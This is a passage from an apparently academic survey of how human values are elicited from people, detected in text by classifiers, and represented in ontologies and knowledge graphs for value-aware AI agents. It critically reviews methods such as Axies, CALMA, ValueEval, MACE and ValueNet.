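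The workers in this comparison were also not randomly assigned to the two kinds of list. The 52 who used the Axies lists had taken part in the 2021 evaluation, and the 20 who used Schwartz's list joined for the 2022 paper. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from differences between the two groups of workers.

### Would another group find the same values?

If the list of values depends on who makes it, then the agent's values do too. The two groups' lists look quite different, with only "autonomy" appearing by name in both Covid-19 lists and only "community" and "support" in both energy lists. Liscio and colleagues argue that the lists are still consistent, because similar concerns appear under different names.

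Their test uses the workers' labels, counting an opinion as expressing a value if at least two of its three workers chose that value. To compare a value from one group's list with a value from the other's, the researchers divide the number of opinions that express both values by the number that express either. The result, called the Jaccard similarity, is 0 if the two values have no opinions in common and 1 if they cover the same ones. Every value in one list had a similarity above zero with at least one value in the other list for the same context. For example, "planning for rainy days" in one energy list was linked to "technical reliability" in the other.

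A similarity above zero is a very weak test. Two values that cover ten opinions each and share one would have a similarity of 0.05 and would pass. Schwartz's list nearly passes too. Liscio and colleagues compared each of his ten values with each of the four Axies lists and found a link in all but one of these 40 comparisons, the one between "conformity" and the second group's energy list. Yet they describe the links to Schwartz's values as weak overall. They acknowledge that they judged consistency qualitatively, without statistical tests, and that better-designed experiments need to confirm it.

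Even if the two groups found the same concerns, they divided them up differently. This affects an agent that weights all labels equally, just as the choice between Schwartz's ten and 19 values did. Liscio and colleagues match "fairness" in the second energy list to "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" in the first, so fairness would get about 8% of the total weight with one list and 14% with the other.

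### Whose opinions, and whose reading of them

The annotators were all highly educated, between 20 and 35 years old, and living in the Netherlands. They interpreted comments from people of all ages, and nobody asked the commenters whether the values were right. An older resident who complains about wind turbines may be thinking of the view she grew up with, the value of her house, or a council that never consulted her. Three young researchers could settle on "landscape preservation" without noticing the alternatives, and discussing the comment together would help only if they started from different assumptions.

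The evaluation also did not test whether the language processing helped, because it had no comparison group that read opinions in random order and merged values without suggestions. Farthest-first selection may well have saved time or revealed rare values, but the experiments cannot show whether it did. Liscio and colleagues propose such a comparison as future work.

Axies requires the context to be defined in advance. The Covid-19 list reflects what residents wrote, and Liscio and colleagues note that it may not suit healthcare providers. Participants in the consultation were also explaining their choices among options that the organisers had selected, so concerns unrelated to those options were unlikely to appear. As an alternative, the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes a "moral graph", in which participants state the contexts where a value applies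 and say which of two values is wiser in a given context. An algorithm then works out which values should guide a model in each situation. This removes the need to fix a single context at the start, but it requires broad agreement that one value is wiser than another, which is much more than agreeing that both values are present.

### Discussion instead of clustering

Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) developed CALMA, a procedure in which the people concerned name the values themselves, to find the "axes" along which a community would want to judge a language model. They object to standard axes such as helpfulness and harmlessness because researchers usually choose them, often from a Western point of view.

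The procedure has four stages. First, participants learn about the setting in which people will use the model and practise the method on an unrelated topic so that the examples don't influence them. They then talk to the model about whatever they like. Next, they label its answers with the values they notice and group their labels. Finally, they meet to discuss the labels, agree on a set of axes, and write a definition with examples for each.

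Soni and colleagues tested CALMA on a history tutor for secondary schools, with 11 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals from India. The MIT students' labels for the same answer about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the students mostly meant racial and cultural framing, while the Indian participants meant religious and colonial bias. Automatically merging labels by their wording, or taking a majority vote on the word "bias", would have hidden this difference. The researchers conclude that dialogue is a better way to interpret such labels than automated clustering or voting.

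The example shows what can go wrong, but Soni and colleagues did not test how often it does by running clustering or voting on the same labels. CALMA also uses some automation. Before the discussion, participants looked at a map on which the researchers had arranged the labels by similarity of meaning. Soni and colleagues also suggest automating some of the clustering so that the procedure can reach more people. Axies includes a discussion of every merger. In both procedures, a program suggests which labels belong together and people decide, but CALMA's participants also wrote the labels about their own conversations, so they could explain what they had meant.

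CALMA also has drawbacks. Until the researchers improved the training, participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe an answer without judging it. Only six of the students and 12 of the Indian participants joined the final discussions. The Indian group met online, lost time to technical problems, and ended with 11 axes, while the students ended with six. Some of the Indian participants said they had too little time to reach a consensus, and others said they had been inflexible. Soni and colleagues warn that neither group was a representative sample, so the axes do not show what Americans or Indians want from a history tutor.

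Some of the axes are not values, if values are ideas about what is desirable. "Complexity", for example, is a scale, and a ten-year-old and a historian would want answers at different points on it. Storing it as a value would not determine whether an agent should aim for more or less complexity. Participants were supposed to choose the axes separately from the positions on them, and one objected that a value only becomes apparent through the position people take.

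Participants who speak for themselves also name general values. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people who discussed AI in research repeatedly named scientific integrity and reliability, which belong to that context. They also named sustainability, care and respect, which they wanted to uphold outside it too. A designer who asks only for context-specific values could miss these, so it may be better to list the context-specific values first and then check that list against a general one.

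### Letting a language model propose the values

A language model could read all 59,461 comments, which would remove the need for a selection rule. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to break free text into separate perceptions and measure the values in each. The paper criticises lists like Schwartz's for reflecting the theorist's own views, leaving things out and failing to adapt to specific contexts. But it still defines values as stable across situations, and it studies the values of language models rather than those of residents. Whether an automated search produces a context-specific list therefore depends on which texts the model reads and what its instructions count as a value.

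In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) identified values in real conversations with language models and arranged them in a hierarchy. Real conversations have an advantage over a consultation because people are not limited to options an organiser has chosen. The hierarchy lets a designer decide later how specific the values should be. But these values, like Obi and colleagues' categories, partly reflect what people use chatbots for, so a council could not assume that they cover what residents care about in energy policy.

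*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which builds its own hierarchy of values from everyday dilemmas, describes a common method in which researchers turn texts into vectors, group them with a program, and then label the groups. The paper cites a warning that such methods can reproduce cultural and social biases from the training data, and so need validation and stability checks. A researcher can easily measure stability by running the procedure twice and counting how many values recur. But stability is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups of people, because a model can misread a text the same way in both runs. Running models from different developers would help only to the extent that their training data differ.

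People can also choose the values themselves and use a language model only to find those values in large amounts of text. *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, surveyed 205 people and kept 40 values. It then selected five to ten keywords for each value by hand from Sri Lankan cultural texts, news archives and policy documents, and used a language model to find the values in text. Many more people have a say in which values stay on the list than in Axies, but they have less say in what the values mean, because they respond to finished labels instead of debating where one value ends and another begins. A survey can remove values that people reject, but it can add missing ones only if respondents can write in their own.

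## Recognising values in text

Once a council has a list of values, it still has to find out which of them its residents care about. In the Dutch energy consultation, this would mean reading 3,221 comments. A value classifier is a program that automates this reading. It takes a text and a fixed list of values, such as one produced with Axies, and labels the text yes or no for each value, so a text can express several values or none.

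A program that recognises values in text could help an agent designer give each simulated resident priorities based on what a real resident wrote. It could also help an assistant learn what its user cares about without a questionnaire. In both cases the program first needs examples, so people usually have to label thousands of texts by hand.

### How the ValueEval data were made

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the data for ValueEval'23, a competition between value classifiers. Each of the 9,324 arguments has a conclusion, such as "We should end the use of economic sanctions", a premise of about 24 words, and a note of whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion.

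The list has 54 fine-grained values, worded as short phrases such as "have privacy", "be creative" and "have a safe country". They belong to 20 categories, made up of Schwartz's 19 values and "universalism: objectivity", which covers being logical and having an objective view.

About half of the arguments came from an earlier data set that already had labels. For 4,780 new arguments, three paid annotators each answered 54 yes/no questions per argument, 774,360 answers in total. A statistical model called MACE then combined the three answers to each question into one label.

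MACE assumes that every question has one true answer. An annotator either gives that answer or responds out of habit, for instance by saying yes to everything. The model estimates how reliable each annotator is from how well her answers fit with everyone else's, and gives reliable annotators more influence. Suppose one annotator knows the answer 90% of the time and two others 40% of the time, and all three flip a coin when they don't know. The first is then right 95% of the time and the other two 70%. If the first says yes and the others say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are

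yes : no = (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3) : (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 3.5 : 1

The fused label is yes, although a majority vote would have said no.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues checked 727 arguments by hand and corrected labels where necessary. The 727 included arguments with borderline MACE results and all the arguments from two unusual sources, the *New York Times* and the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic texts. The conclusions in both sources often refer to values themselves, which had confused some annotators.

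### What fusion discards

MACE works well when annotators disagree because some of them are careless, but it is less suitable when a text has more than one reasonable reading. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the ValueEval data, an argument that a multi-party system would bring "many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked it to universalism, because such a system can give everyone equal opportunities. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, because several parties may solve problems better than one and so make citizens safer.

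Suppose a third annotator had chosen only achievement, and MACE rated all three equally reliable. The fused label would be achievement alone. It would omit Alice's reading and half of Bob's, and it wouldn't show that the annotators had disagreed. A classifier trained on the label would learn that people who argue this way care about success. If Alice often reads arguments differently from the others, MACE will rate her as less reliable and give her answers less weight elsewhere too, however careful she is.

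Agreement among annotators can also mislead. The arguments include Chinese, Indian and Islamic material, but all the annotators had a Western background. Three of them could all interpret a passage from the *Nahj al-Balagha* in a way that few Muslim readers would, and MACE would treat their agreement as evidence that they were right.

### How well programs find the values

Counting a classifier's correct yes/no answers is a misleading way to score it when most of the correct answers are no. In the earlier version of the ValueEval data, 8% of the labels were yes, so a program that always answered no would get 92% of them right. A standard language model trained on those data also got 92% right, but on average it found only 19% of the cases where a value was present.

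Researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the program's yes answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1. The macro-F1 is the average score over all the values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tests classifiers on data from a later competition, ValueEval'24, which contains 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, labelled for Schwartz's 19 values. The best system averages the outputs of three models and has a macro-F1 of 0.332. If precision and recall were equal, about two thirds of the labels it assigned would be wrong, and it would miss about two thirds of the correct ones. The classifiers were much better at the simpler task of detecting whether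 a sentence expresses any value, with an F1 of about 0.73.

The average hides large differences between values. The table gives some scores for a single model, which had a macro-F1 of 0.315.

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | 0.578 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.466 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.151 |
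| Humility | 0.2% | 0.021 |

The programs generally detected common values better than rare ones, but vocabulary also mattered. Concern for nature is rare in these texts but the easiest value to detect, presumably because people who write about it use words like "climate" and "conservation". Independence of action is more common but has no such vocabulary. More labelled sentences would probably help with humility, which had only 107 training examples, but may help less with independence of action. If an agent designer relied on these programs, the simulated residents would seem to care about nature and tradition partly because those values are easy to detect.

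The designer also has to choose a threshold, which is the probability a value must reach before the program counts it as present. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the program rarely reports uncommon values. Yeste and Rosso lowered the threshold to about 0.3, which raised the macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315, a larger gain than they got from giving the model any extra information. The number of values a program finds in someone's writing therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to that person.

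After allowing for how common each value is, Yeste and Rosso found that the program tended to confuse values that are close together on Schwartz's circle, such as stimulation and hedonism. In many cases its answer was defensible, and the annotators had chosen a neighbouring value. The tendency was modest, so a designer can't assume that a wrong label is always close to the right one.

These scores don't measure what the largest language models can do. Yeste and Rosso tested only programs that run on one consumer graphics card and left out much larger proprietary models. The best single chat model they tried, with 9 billion parameters, scored 0.238.

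Errors in recognising values matter less when the results describe a group than when they describe one person. Suppose a value occurs in 50 of the 1,000 sentences submitted to a consultation, and a program detects it with precision and recall of one third. The program flags 50 sentences, about 17 of them correctly. The total is right even though most of the flags are wrong, so it could still describe the consultation as a whole. A profile of a single resident who wrote five sentences would be nearly useless.

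Even totals can mislead when a designer compares groups. The single model's macro-F1 was 0.361 on sentences translated from Hebrew, 0.231 on sentences translated from Italian and 0.254 on sentences originally in English. The English sentences expressed values less often than the translated ones, and when Yeste and Rosso matched the two sets for this frequency, they found no evidence that translation itself made a difference. A designer who compares two communities with one classifier should still check its errors in each, or she may mistake a difference in accuracy for a difference in values.

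### Predicting disagreement

One label per text may hide reasonable disagreement, so a program could instead predict where people will disagree. Homayounirad and colleagues tried this on the individual annotators' answers from ValueEval, before these were merged into one label. They used the eight most frequently chosen categories and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. They counted an argument as subjective for a value if the four did not all give the same answer.

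Annotators agreed more on some values than on others. By the usual conventions for Fleiss' kappa, agreement was substantial for "benevolence: dependability", moderate for "power: resources" and "security: personal", and only fair for "achievement", "security: societal" and "universalism: concern". Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that people interpret achievement more subjectively than universalism because it is tied to their own goals. The kappa scores give little support for this, since agreement was only fair for both values.

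One way to predict whether annotators will disagree is to predict each annotator's answers and check whether they differ. Another is to learn directly from past disagreements. In a comparison of the two, the direct method had an average F1 of up to 0.80, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for predicting each annotator's answers and 0.51 for random guessing.

Small errors can make the indirect method unreliable. Suppose all four annotators agree about an argument, and the program predicts each one's answer correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all four right in 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases. In the other 34%, it almost always reports a disagreement that doesn't exist.

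The gap between the methods may still be smaller than it looks. To train the direct method, Homayounirad and colleagues added paraphrases until subjective and non-subjective cases were about equally common, which they could not do for the indirect method. Random guessing had a precision of 0.53, which equals the share of subjective cases in the test data. This suggests that the direct method was also tested on balanced data, where a high F1 is easier to reach. Its score could be lower on real comments, which include fewer subjective cases.

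A warning that people are likely to disagree is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The council could ask more people to label the comment, or a moderator could ask the resident what she meant. But the warning doesn't distinguish disagreement caused by an ambiguous comment from disagreement caused by inattentive labellers, and Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that their data mix the two.

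### Predicting how one person reads a text

Another option is to predict each person's reading separately. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five computer science students to label 50 comments from the Dutch energy consultation with the 54 ValueEval values, and grouped these labels into the 20 categories. The students hardly agreed more often than chance (kappa = 0.014), although they agreed fairly well about the topic of each comment (0.51). They had been told to follow their own perspective, so the low agreement does not simply reflect poor work, but it left almost no common labels for a classifier to learn.

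The students also labelled each comment's sentiment, emotions, main argument and topic. Dobrinoiu and colleagues gave these labels to a language model with 8 billion parameters to see if they would help it predict which values a student saw in a comment. The table compares the model's F1 scores without any information about the student with its scores when it had all four kinds of label from that student for the comment and nine similar ones.

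| Student | No information | All four kinds of label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.298 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.339 |
| 5 | 0.228 | 0.444 |
| Average | 0.217 | 0.351 |

The scores rose for every student, and most for the one who knew the most about value theory. Giving the model only one kind of label did not improve scores on average. The result suggests that people have a consistent way of reading that a program can partly learn, but five students and 50 comments are too few to be sure. The method would also be awkward to use, because a person has to label a new comment's sentiment, emotions, argument and topic before the program can predict which values they see in it. It would be easier to ask them about the values directly.

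These predictions concern the reader's interpretation. As with Axies, nobody asked the writers what they meant, so even if the predictions scored perfectly, the council would learn only how a particular student understands its residents.

### An inventory without a fixed list

Huang and colleagues drew their list of values from conversations instead of fixing it in advance. They collected 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answers required interpretation as well as facts. A version of Claude then labelled the values it found in each conversation with short phrases. This produced 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for its users.

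The two numbers are not comparable, because the program included values implied by the assistant's advice but counted only the values that users stated directly, to protect their privacy. For example, a user choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion might write that she wants everyone to come and the reunion to strengthen the family's bonds. The program should record "family bonds", but not infer that she cares about including relatives with less money. The program found no user values in 54.9% of the conversations.

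To organise the assistant's values, Huang and colleagues sorted phrases with similar vectors into 266 small groups, combined these into 26 larger ones, and finally into five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. They edited the group names by hand. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions.

Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations in 98.8% of cases. Accepting a suggested value is much easier than choosing the same one independently, so this figure is not directly comparable with the much lower agreement among annotators in the other studies. Alice and Bob, for example, might each have accepted the other's reading of the argument about political parties if a program had proposed it. The figure also doesn't measure how many values the program missed.

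The most common user values were authenticity (3.8% of the conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). These percentages show how often users brought up a value with an AI assistant. Someone who asks for a clearer cover letter wants the letter to be clear, but she may care far more about supporting her children, which she has no reason to mention. A designer could use the inventory to find values missing from her own list, but not to decide how much weight to give each one.

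### Mentioning, endorsing and ranking a value

Imagine three comments on a proposed wind farm:

| Comment | What it shows about sustainability |
|---|---|
| "The council talks about nothing but sustainability." | The writer mentions it |
| "Sustainability is important to me." | The writer endorses it |
| "I'd give up my view of the lake for clean energy." | The writer ranks it above the landscape, at least here |

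A classifier that detects whether a value is present could return a positive result for all three. An agent acting for these residents needs to tell them apart, because the first resident may oppose the wind farm and only the third has said what she would give up for it.

The training data make it hard to recognise values in text. Annotators of the ValueEval'24 data recorded whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained (held back). Yeste and Rosso followed earlier work in merging the two categories, so a call to protect a forest and a report of its destruction could get the same label. Keeping the categories separate would help only partly, because 89% of the documents are news articles, and a journalist can report a minister's promise to protect the forest without sharing the minister's values.

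The arguments in ValueEval'23 don't reliably show which values their writers endorse, even though people usually appeal to values they expect others to accept. Nearly four fifths of the arguments come from a collection whose contributors had to write one argument for and one against the same proposal. A contributor may have defended economic sanctions for the sake of security and then attacked them for the sake of fairness. The labels can be correct for both arguments without showing which of these values the contributor holds.

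A program can look for endorsement separately. Huang and colleagues also classified how the assistant responded to its users' values, on a scale from strong support to strong resistance, with a separate category for replies that redirected the user to another perspective. A designer could similarly have annotators label whether the writer of each resident's comment supports the value, rejects it or only reports it. Annotators would probably disagree about some of these labels too.

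Counting how often people mention a value does not show how highly they rank it, because the topic strongly affects what they mention. In the ValueEval'23 data, "have good health" applies to 27.5% of the arguments from the *New York Times* but only 13.6% of those in the largest collection. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had selected the newspaper's editorials using keywords such as "coronavirus" and "epidemics". Similarly, a consultation about wind farms will produce many mentions of sustainability, even from residents who care more about their energy bills.

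To find out how residents rank their values, the council needs to know what they would give up. The Dutch consultations recorded some of this, because participants also had to choose between policy options. If a resident praises sustainability and then picks the cheapest option, a classifier given only her comment will miss the conflict. The conflict gives the council a reason to ask about her choice, since she may sincerely value sustainability but doubt that the greener option would work.

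## Storing values in ontologies and knowledge graphs

A value classifier labels a text with a string such as "societal security". A program can't work out from the string alone that this value is related to "security", or which other values it tends to conflict with. An *ontology* records these relationships in machine-readable form. It defines classes of things, relations between them, and axioms, which are statements that hold for every member of a class. A program called a reasoner can then derive facts that nobody entered. A *knowledge graph* stores large numbers of individual facts as linked nodes, usually using the classes and relations of an ontology.

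Both are built from triples, each of which links two things by a relation. Here are four triples about patriotism, slightly simplified:

| Thing | Relation | Thing |
|---|---|---|
| Patriotism | is an instance of | societal security |
| Societal security | is a kind of | security |
| Security | is a kind of | conservation |
| Conservation | has the opposite motivation to | openness to change |

A reasoner can conclude that patriotism belongs to conservation and that its motivation opposes openness to change. The conclusion depends on the first triple, which is the most debatable of the four.

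### ValueNet and its modules

*Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) describes an ontology that holds several theories of values. This ontology is different from VALUENET, a data set of short scenarios labelled with values. It represents each value as a *semantic frame*, a term from linguistics for the typical structure of a kind of situation. The frame for harm, for instance, has a role for a victim, and a particular assault is an occurrence of the frame in which a particular person fills that role.

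ValueNet's core module defines the general notion of a value and three kinds of situation that involve one. In a *recognition*, someone notes that a value is present; in a *commitment*, someone is committed to it; and in an *appraisal*, someone judges a situation by it. Recognition and commitment differ roughly as mentioning a value differs from endorsing it.

Each theory has its own module. The module for Schwartz's theory contains his 19 values and defines the four higher-order groups by each value's attitude (growth or self-protection) and focus (personal or social).

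| Group | Attitude | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Growth only | Personal only |
| Self-transcendence | Growth only | Social only |
| Conservation | Self-protection only | Either |
| Self-enhancement | Either | Personal only |

The module can therefore answer questions such as "Which values have a social focus?" and "What is the opposing motivation of this value?" It can also record that one value is more important than another across cultures, but it has no relation for one person's priorities, so it cannot store a value system.

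The module for Moral Foundations Theory is simpler and consists of six pairs of a value and its violation, such as care and harm or authority and subversion. Schwartz's values oppose other values instead of being paired with violations.

De Giorgis (2023), in *Ethics in the Flesh*, adds a module for a theory that derives morality from seven strategies of cooperation. The module has its own node for fairness, with unfairness as its opposite, whereas Moral Foundations Theory opposes fairness to cheating. Separate nodes keep a program from confusing the two ideas just because they share a word. The cooperation theory also builds complex moral ideas by combining simple ones, so De Giorgis generated a class for each of the 16,637 possible combinations. The classes record which simple ideas are present but not how they are related. He points out that fraternity and a war between clans could both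 combine family values with group loyalty.

### An argument about a painting

De Giorgis and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with two imagined gallery visitors looking at a painting of Pietro Micca, an Italian patriot who died blowing up a tunnel to keep enemy soldiers out. One visitor admires his patriotism, while the other thinks self-preservation matters more.

ValueNet places patriotism under both societal security and caring, and self-preservation under independence of action. The reasoner infers that patriotism, the first visitor's value, has a social focus and that self-preservation, the second visitor's, has a personal one. It also infers that patriotism is opposed to openness to change, the group that contains independence of action. The quarrel can therefore be explained as a conflict between values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

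But Schwartz's definition of security includes the safety of the self, so self-preservation could just as well count as personal security. It would then belong to conservation, as patriotism partly does, and the reasoner would infer that the visitors have something in common. Both conclusions are logically valid, and they differ because of how self-preservation is classified.

Schwartz's circle describes tendencies, but axioms allow no exceptions, which also makes patriotism difficult to represent. As societal security, it can have only a self-protective attitude, and as caring, it can have only a growth attitude. A reasoner accepts this as long as a single attitude can be both, but it would report a contradiction if someone added the plausible axiom that the two attitudes exclude each other.

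### From words to values

ValueNet uses *triggers* to link word senses, frames and encyclopaedia entries to values. To find the values in a sentence, a program called FRED first turns the sentence into a graph of triples. A second program then looks up each node in ValueNet and records any value the node triggers. In "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship", "protest" triggers subversion and "dictatorship" triggers oppression.

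This method can give a reason for every label, whereas an ordinary classifier would return only the labels. For the sentence "Police brutality is a threat to people's trust in institutions", the program detects harm, loyalty and authority. It can show that "police brutality" triggered harm, that "trust" triggered loyalty, and that the harm threatens the loyalty.

The quality of the explanations depends on the quality of the triggers. De Giorgis built the triggers semi-automatically, starting from a few words for each value and searching linked dictionaries and databases for related entries. He picked the relevant frames by hand. For Schwartz's value of power, the starting words were "power", "strength" and "control". The search produced 1,195 entries from WordNet, a dictionary of word senses, along with encyclopaedia entries that included "powerlifting" and "horsepower". The searches for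 hedonism and stimulation produced no WordNet entries.

When De Giorgis ran the program on Reddit comments, more than half of the Schwartz values it detected were power. He suggests this is because many of the comments were about politics. The difference in the number of triggers probably contributed too.

### Folk values

Schwartz's theory and Moral Foundations Theory both aim to apply in every culture. De Giorgis and Gangemi (2023) argue in *That's All Folks* that the theories therefore miss everyday values such as punctuality, fitness, wealth and intelligence. In the paper's example, people can easily say what they look for in a good friend, but they often name qualities that neither theory lists.

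De Giorgis and Gangemi collected more than 350 candidates from lists of "core" or "personal" values, mainly on seven web pages. They removed duplicates such as "winning" and "victory", organised the rest into a hierarchy, and linked them to the values of the two theories where they could. The resulting module has more than 300 folk values with their own triggers. It is less authoritative than a survey because its values come mainly from a few web pages. But it lets a program represent a value like punctuality without first assigning it to one of Schwartz's values.

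De Giorgis and Gangemi tested the module on 306 Reddit comments. Several people had labelled each comment, which made 944 judgements in total. The annotators found a value from Moral Foundations Theory in 228 of these, while the program detected a folk value in 855. De Giorgis and Gangemi regard this as a significant gain in information about moral content. But nobody had labelled the comments for folk values, so the test doesn't measure how often the program is right.

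One of the paper's own examples gives reason to doubt the program's results. A commenter wrote that stealing a politician's data to change "the course of a national election" was worse than the politician's dishonesty. The program detected the folk value of learning because it interpreted "course" as a class, an error that a better language model could fix. It also detected loyalty, partly because of the word "dishonest". This second error comes from the trigger itself, which links a frame covering both honesty and dishonesty to a positive value.

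### Tests against human labels

Human labels do exist for Moral Foundations Theory. De Giorgis used 6,075 tweets to compare the trigger method with other programs that had no training on moral labels. The trigger method's average F1 score was 0.44, against 0.27 for random guessing and 0.45 for the best alternative, a general language model that also received information about the emotions in each tweet. The trigger method's scores ranged from 0.50 for harm to 0.11 for authority.

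The results on the Reddit comments were worse. The program's labels matched those of the five annotators in 38% to 43% of cases. A program that always gave the most common label, usually "non-moral", would have matched them in 61% to 79%. De Giorgis objects that his program looks for every value in a sentence, whereas annotators may name only the main one. When he left out the comments that annotators considered non-moral or only vaguely moral, the trigger method did better than the constant guess for three of the five annotators. This result favors the method slightly, but a council reading real comments can't leave out the non-moral ones in advance.

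### Adding machine learning

*Explainable Moral Values* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) uses the ValueNet ontology to provide evidence to a trained classifier. The method starts from the roles in a sentence. For example, in a sentence about a man going to prison on certain charges, "the man" fills the role of suspect. A reasoner called sandra compares these roles with ValueNet's description of each value and calculates the probability that the sentence fits that description. The classifier receives these probabilities, either alone or with information about the sentence's words.

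The researchers needed sentences with labelled roles, so they had a language model with 7 billion parameters write them. Each prompt contained three example sentences that expressed one of ten values or violations, and the new sentence got the same label. Of 10,000 sentences, 6,844 were usable. The researchers trained eight classifiers on two thirds of these and tested them on the rest. The table shows the accuracy of five of the classifiers. Random guessing would score about 0.10.

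| Classifier | Reasoner only | Words only | Words and reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Adding the reasoner improved most of the classifiers, and LightGBM with both kinds of evidence had the best score. Replacing the word counts with sentence vectors from a language model did not improve on that score.

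These scores may not carry over to real text. No person labelled the sentences, and Lazzari and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may not express the value of the examples in its prompt. The reasoner may also have had an unfair advantage, because the language model that wrote each sentence also labelled its roles, after seeing examples with labelled roles. If the model copied roles from the examples, those roles would partly reveal which prompt it had received. The wording provided similar clues, since names such as "John" and "Sarah" were among the best predictors of several values. On real comments, a separate program would have to find the roles.

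The explanations are also less helpful than promised. In the logistic regression, where the weight of each clue is visible, authority was the only value whose own description was among its ten strongest clues. Care depended more on the descriptions of subversion and harm. A user who asks why a sentence is about care would learn that it resembles subversion, which accurately describes the calculation but hardly explains the label. LightGBM is even harder to explain because it typically combines tens of thousands of decision trees. The single decision tree, which a person can read, scored 0.42. Lazzari and colleagues treat the odd clues as a sign that ValueNet needs finer distinctions. For now, the method may be more dependable for finding such faults.

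A language model can also propose the links between values. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) includes a prompt for generating a causal graph of 17 items, based on Schwartz's theory and common sense, with a short explanation for each link. This is much quicker than writing axioms by hand, but the prompt also calls for as many relevant links as possible, which makes weak links more likely. The items include "anxiety disorder" and "social cynicism", which people don't generally consider desirable, so the result is closer to a map of psychological traits than to an ontology of values.

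### Keeping conflicting readings

A trigger carries no record of who linked it to a value, or when. "Protest" triggers subversion for every reader and period, although many people would connect it with liberty. In *A Knowledge Graph of Values across Space and Time*, Ruskov, Dagioglou and colleagues (2023) object that models like ValueNet treat knowledge about values as universally settled. They built a graph that can hold contradictory interpretations side by side. It was made for VAST, a project on European values in Greek tragedies, 17th-century science and fairy tales.

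A knowledge graph of values can separate *concepts*, such as Schwartz's values, from *terms*, the words people use for them. Both can occur anywhere, but a link between a concept and a term belongs to a particular time and place. The graph can also record who made an interpretation, during which activity, and about which part of a work. Suppose a pupil in Milan says that Little Red Riding Hood's mother shows care when she tells her daughter to stay on the path, and a pupil in Athens says that she demands obedience. The graph can store both readings without contradiction because each triple records what a pupil said about the mother.

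Experts annotate texts for the graph, and members of the public contribute through questionnaires, social media, mind maps and games. Some detail is lost. People rarely label the lines in their mind maps, for example, so Ruskov and colleagues store these as a general relation of relatedness. The graph also has no way to choose between interpretations. This suits historians, who want to compare them, but an agent that has to act on "care" or "obedience" would need an additional rule for choosing whose interpretation to use.

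### An ontology for agents and norms

Unlike ValueNet and the VAST graph, *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that choose between actions. The ontology's main classes are agents, norms, outcomes, values and statements, and it takes Schwartz's values from ValueNet. Researchers in this field use words like "norm" and "alignment" in different ways, and the ontology is meant to give them a common vocabulary.

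An ontology can use a class of statements to represent agents' claims about values. A designer records that a certain agent, in a certain context, claims that a rule promotes equality because of a certain property of the rule, rather than storing "this rule promotes equality" as a fact. Two agents can therefore disagree without making the ontology inconsistent.

| Resource | A question it can answer |
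|---|---|
| ValueNet | Which values are opposed to tradition, and which words in this comment point to it? |
| VAST graph | Who connected this passage with freedom, and when and where? |
| Ontology for value-aware agents | Which agents claim that this rule promotes equality, in which context, and because of which property? |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the ontology by using it to represent three existing theories. In one, norms are evaluated by the states they lead to. In another, norms promote or demote values directly. The third is Osman and d'Inverno's graph, which runs from value labels down to checkable properties. The ontology represented all three without logical inconsistencies, although each needed its own classes. No running system has yet used the ontology to exchange information between agents.

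The test also showed limits on what this kind of representation can compute. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report calculating degrees of alignment for examples from Osman and d'Inverno, but they also say that the ontology language could not always combine numbers as the three theories require. Reasoners for this language also treat a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so if no conflict between two norms is recorded, they cannot infer that there is none. A designer can use the ontology to store what a degree of alignment refers to and who claims it, but will often need other software to calculate it.

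### When is the value served?

Suppose a council is choosing between a rule that bans protests in the main square and one that guarantees them. Both trigger subversion in ValueNet because both contain the word "protest". The graph of each sentence preserves the difference between banning and guaranteeing, and a designer could write a further rule to interpret it. But that would only establish what the text says, not what effect it has. If the police refuse every application to protest, for example, the guarantee does not increase liberty.

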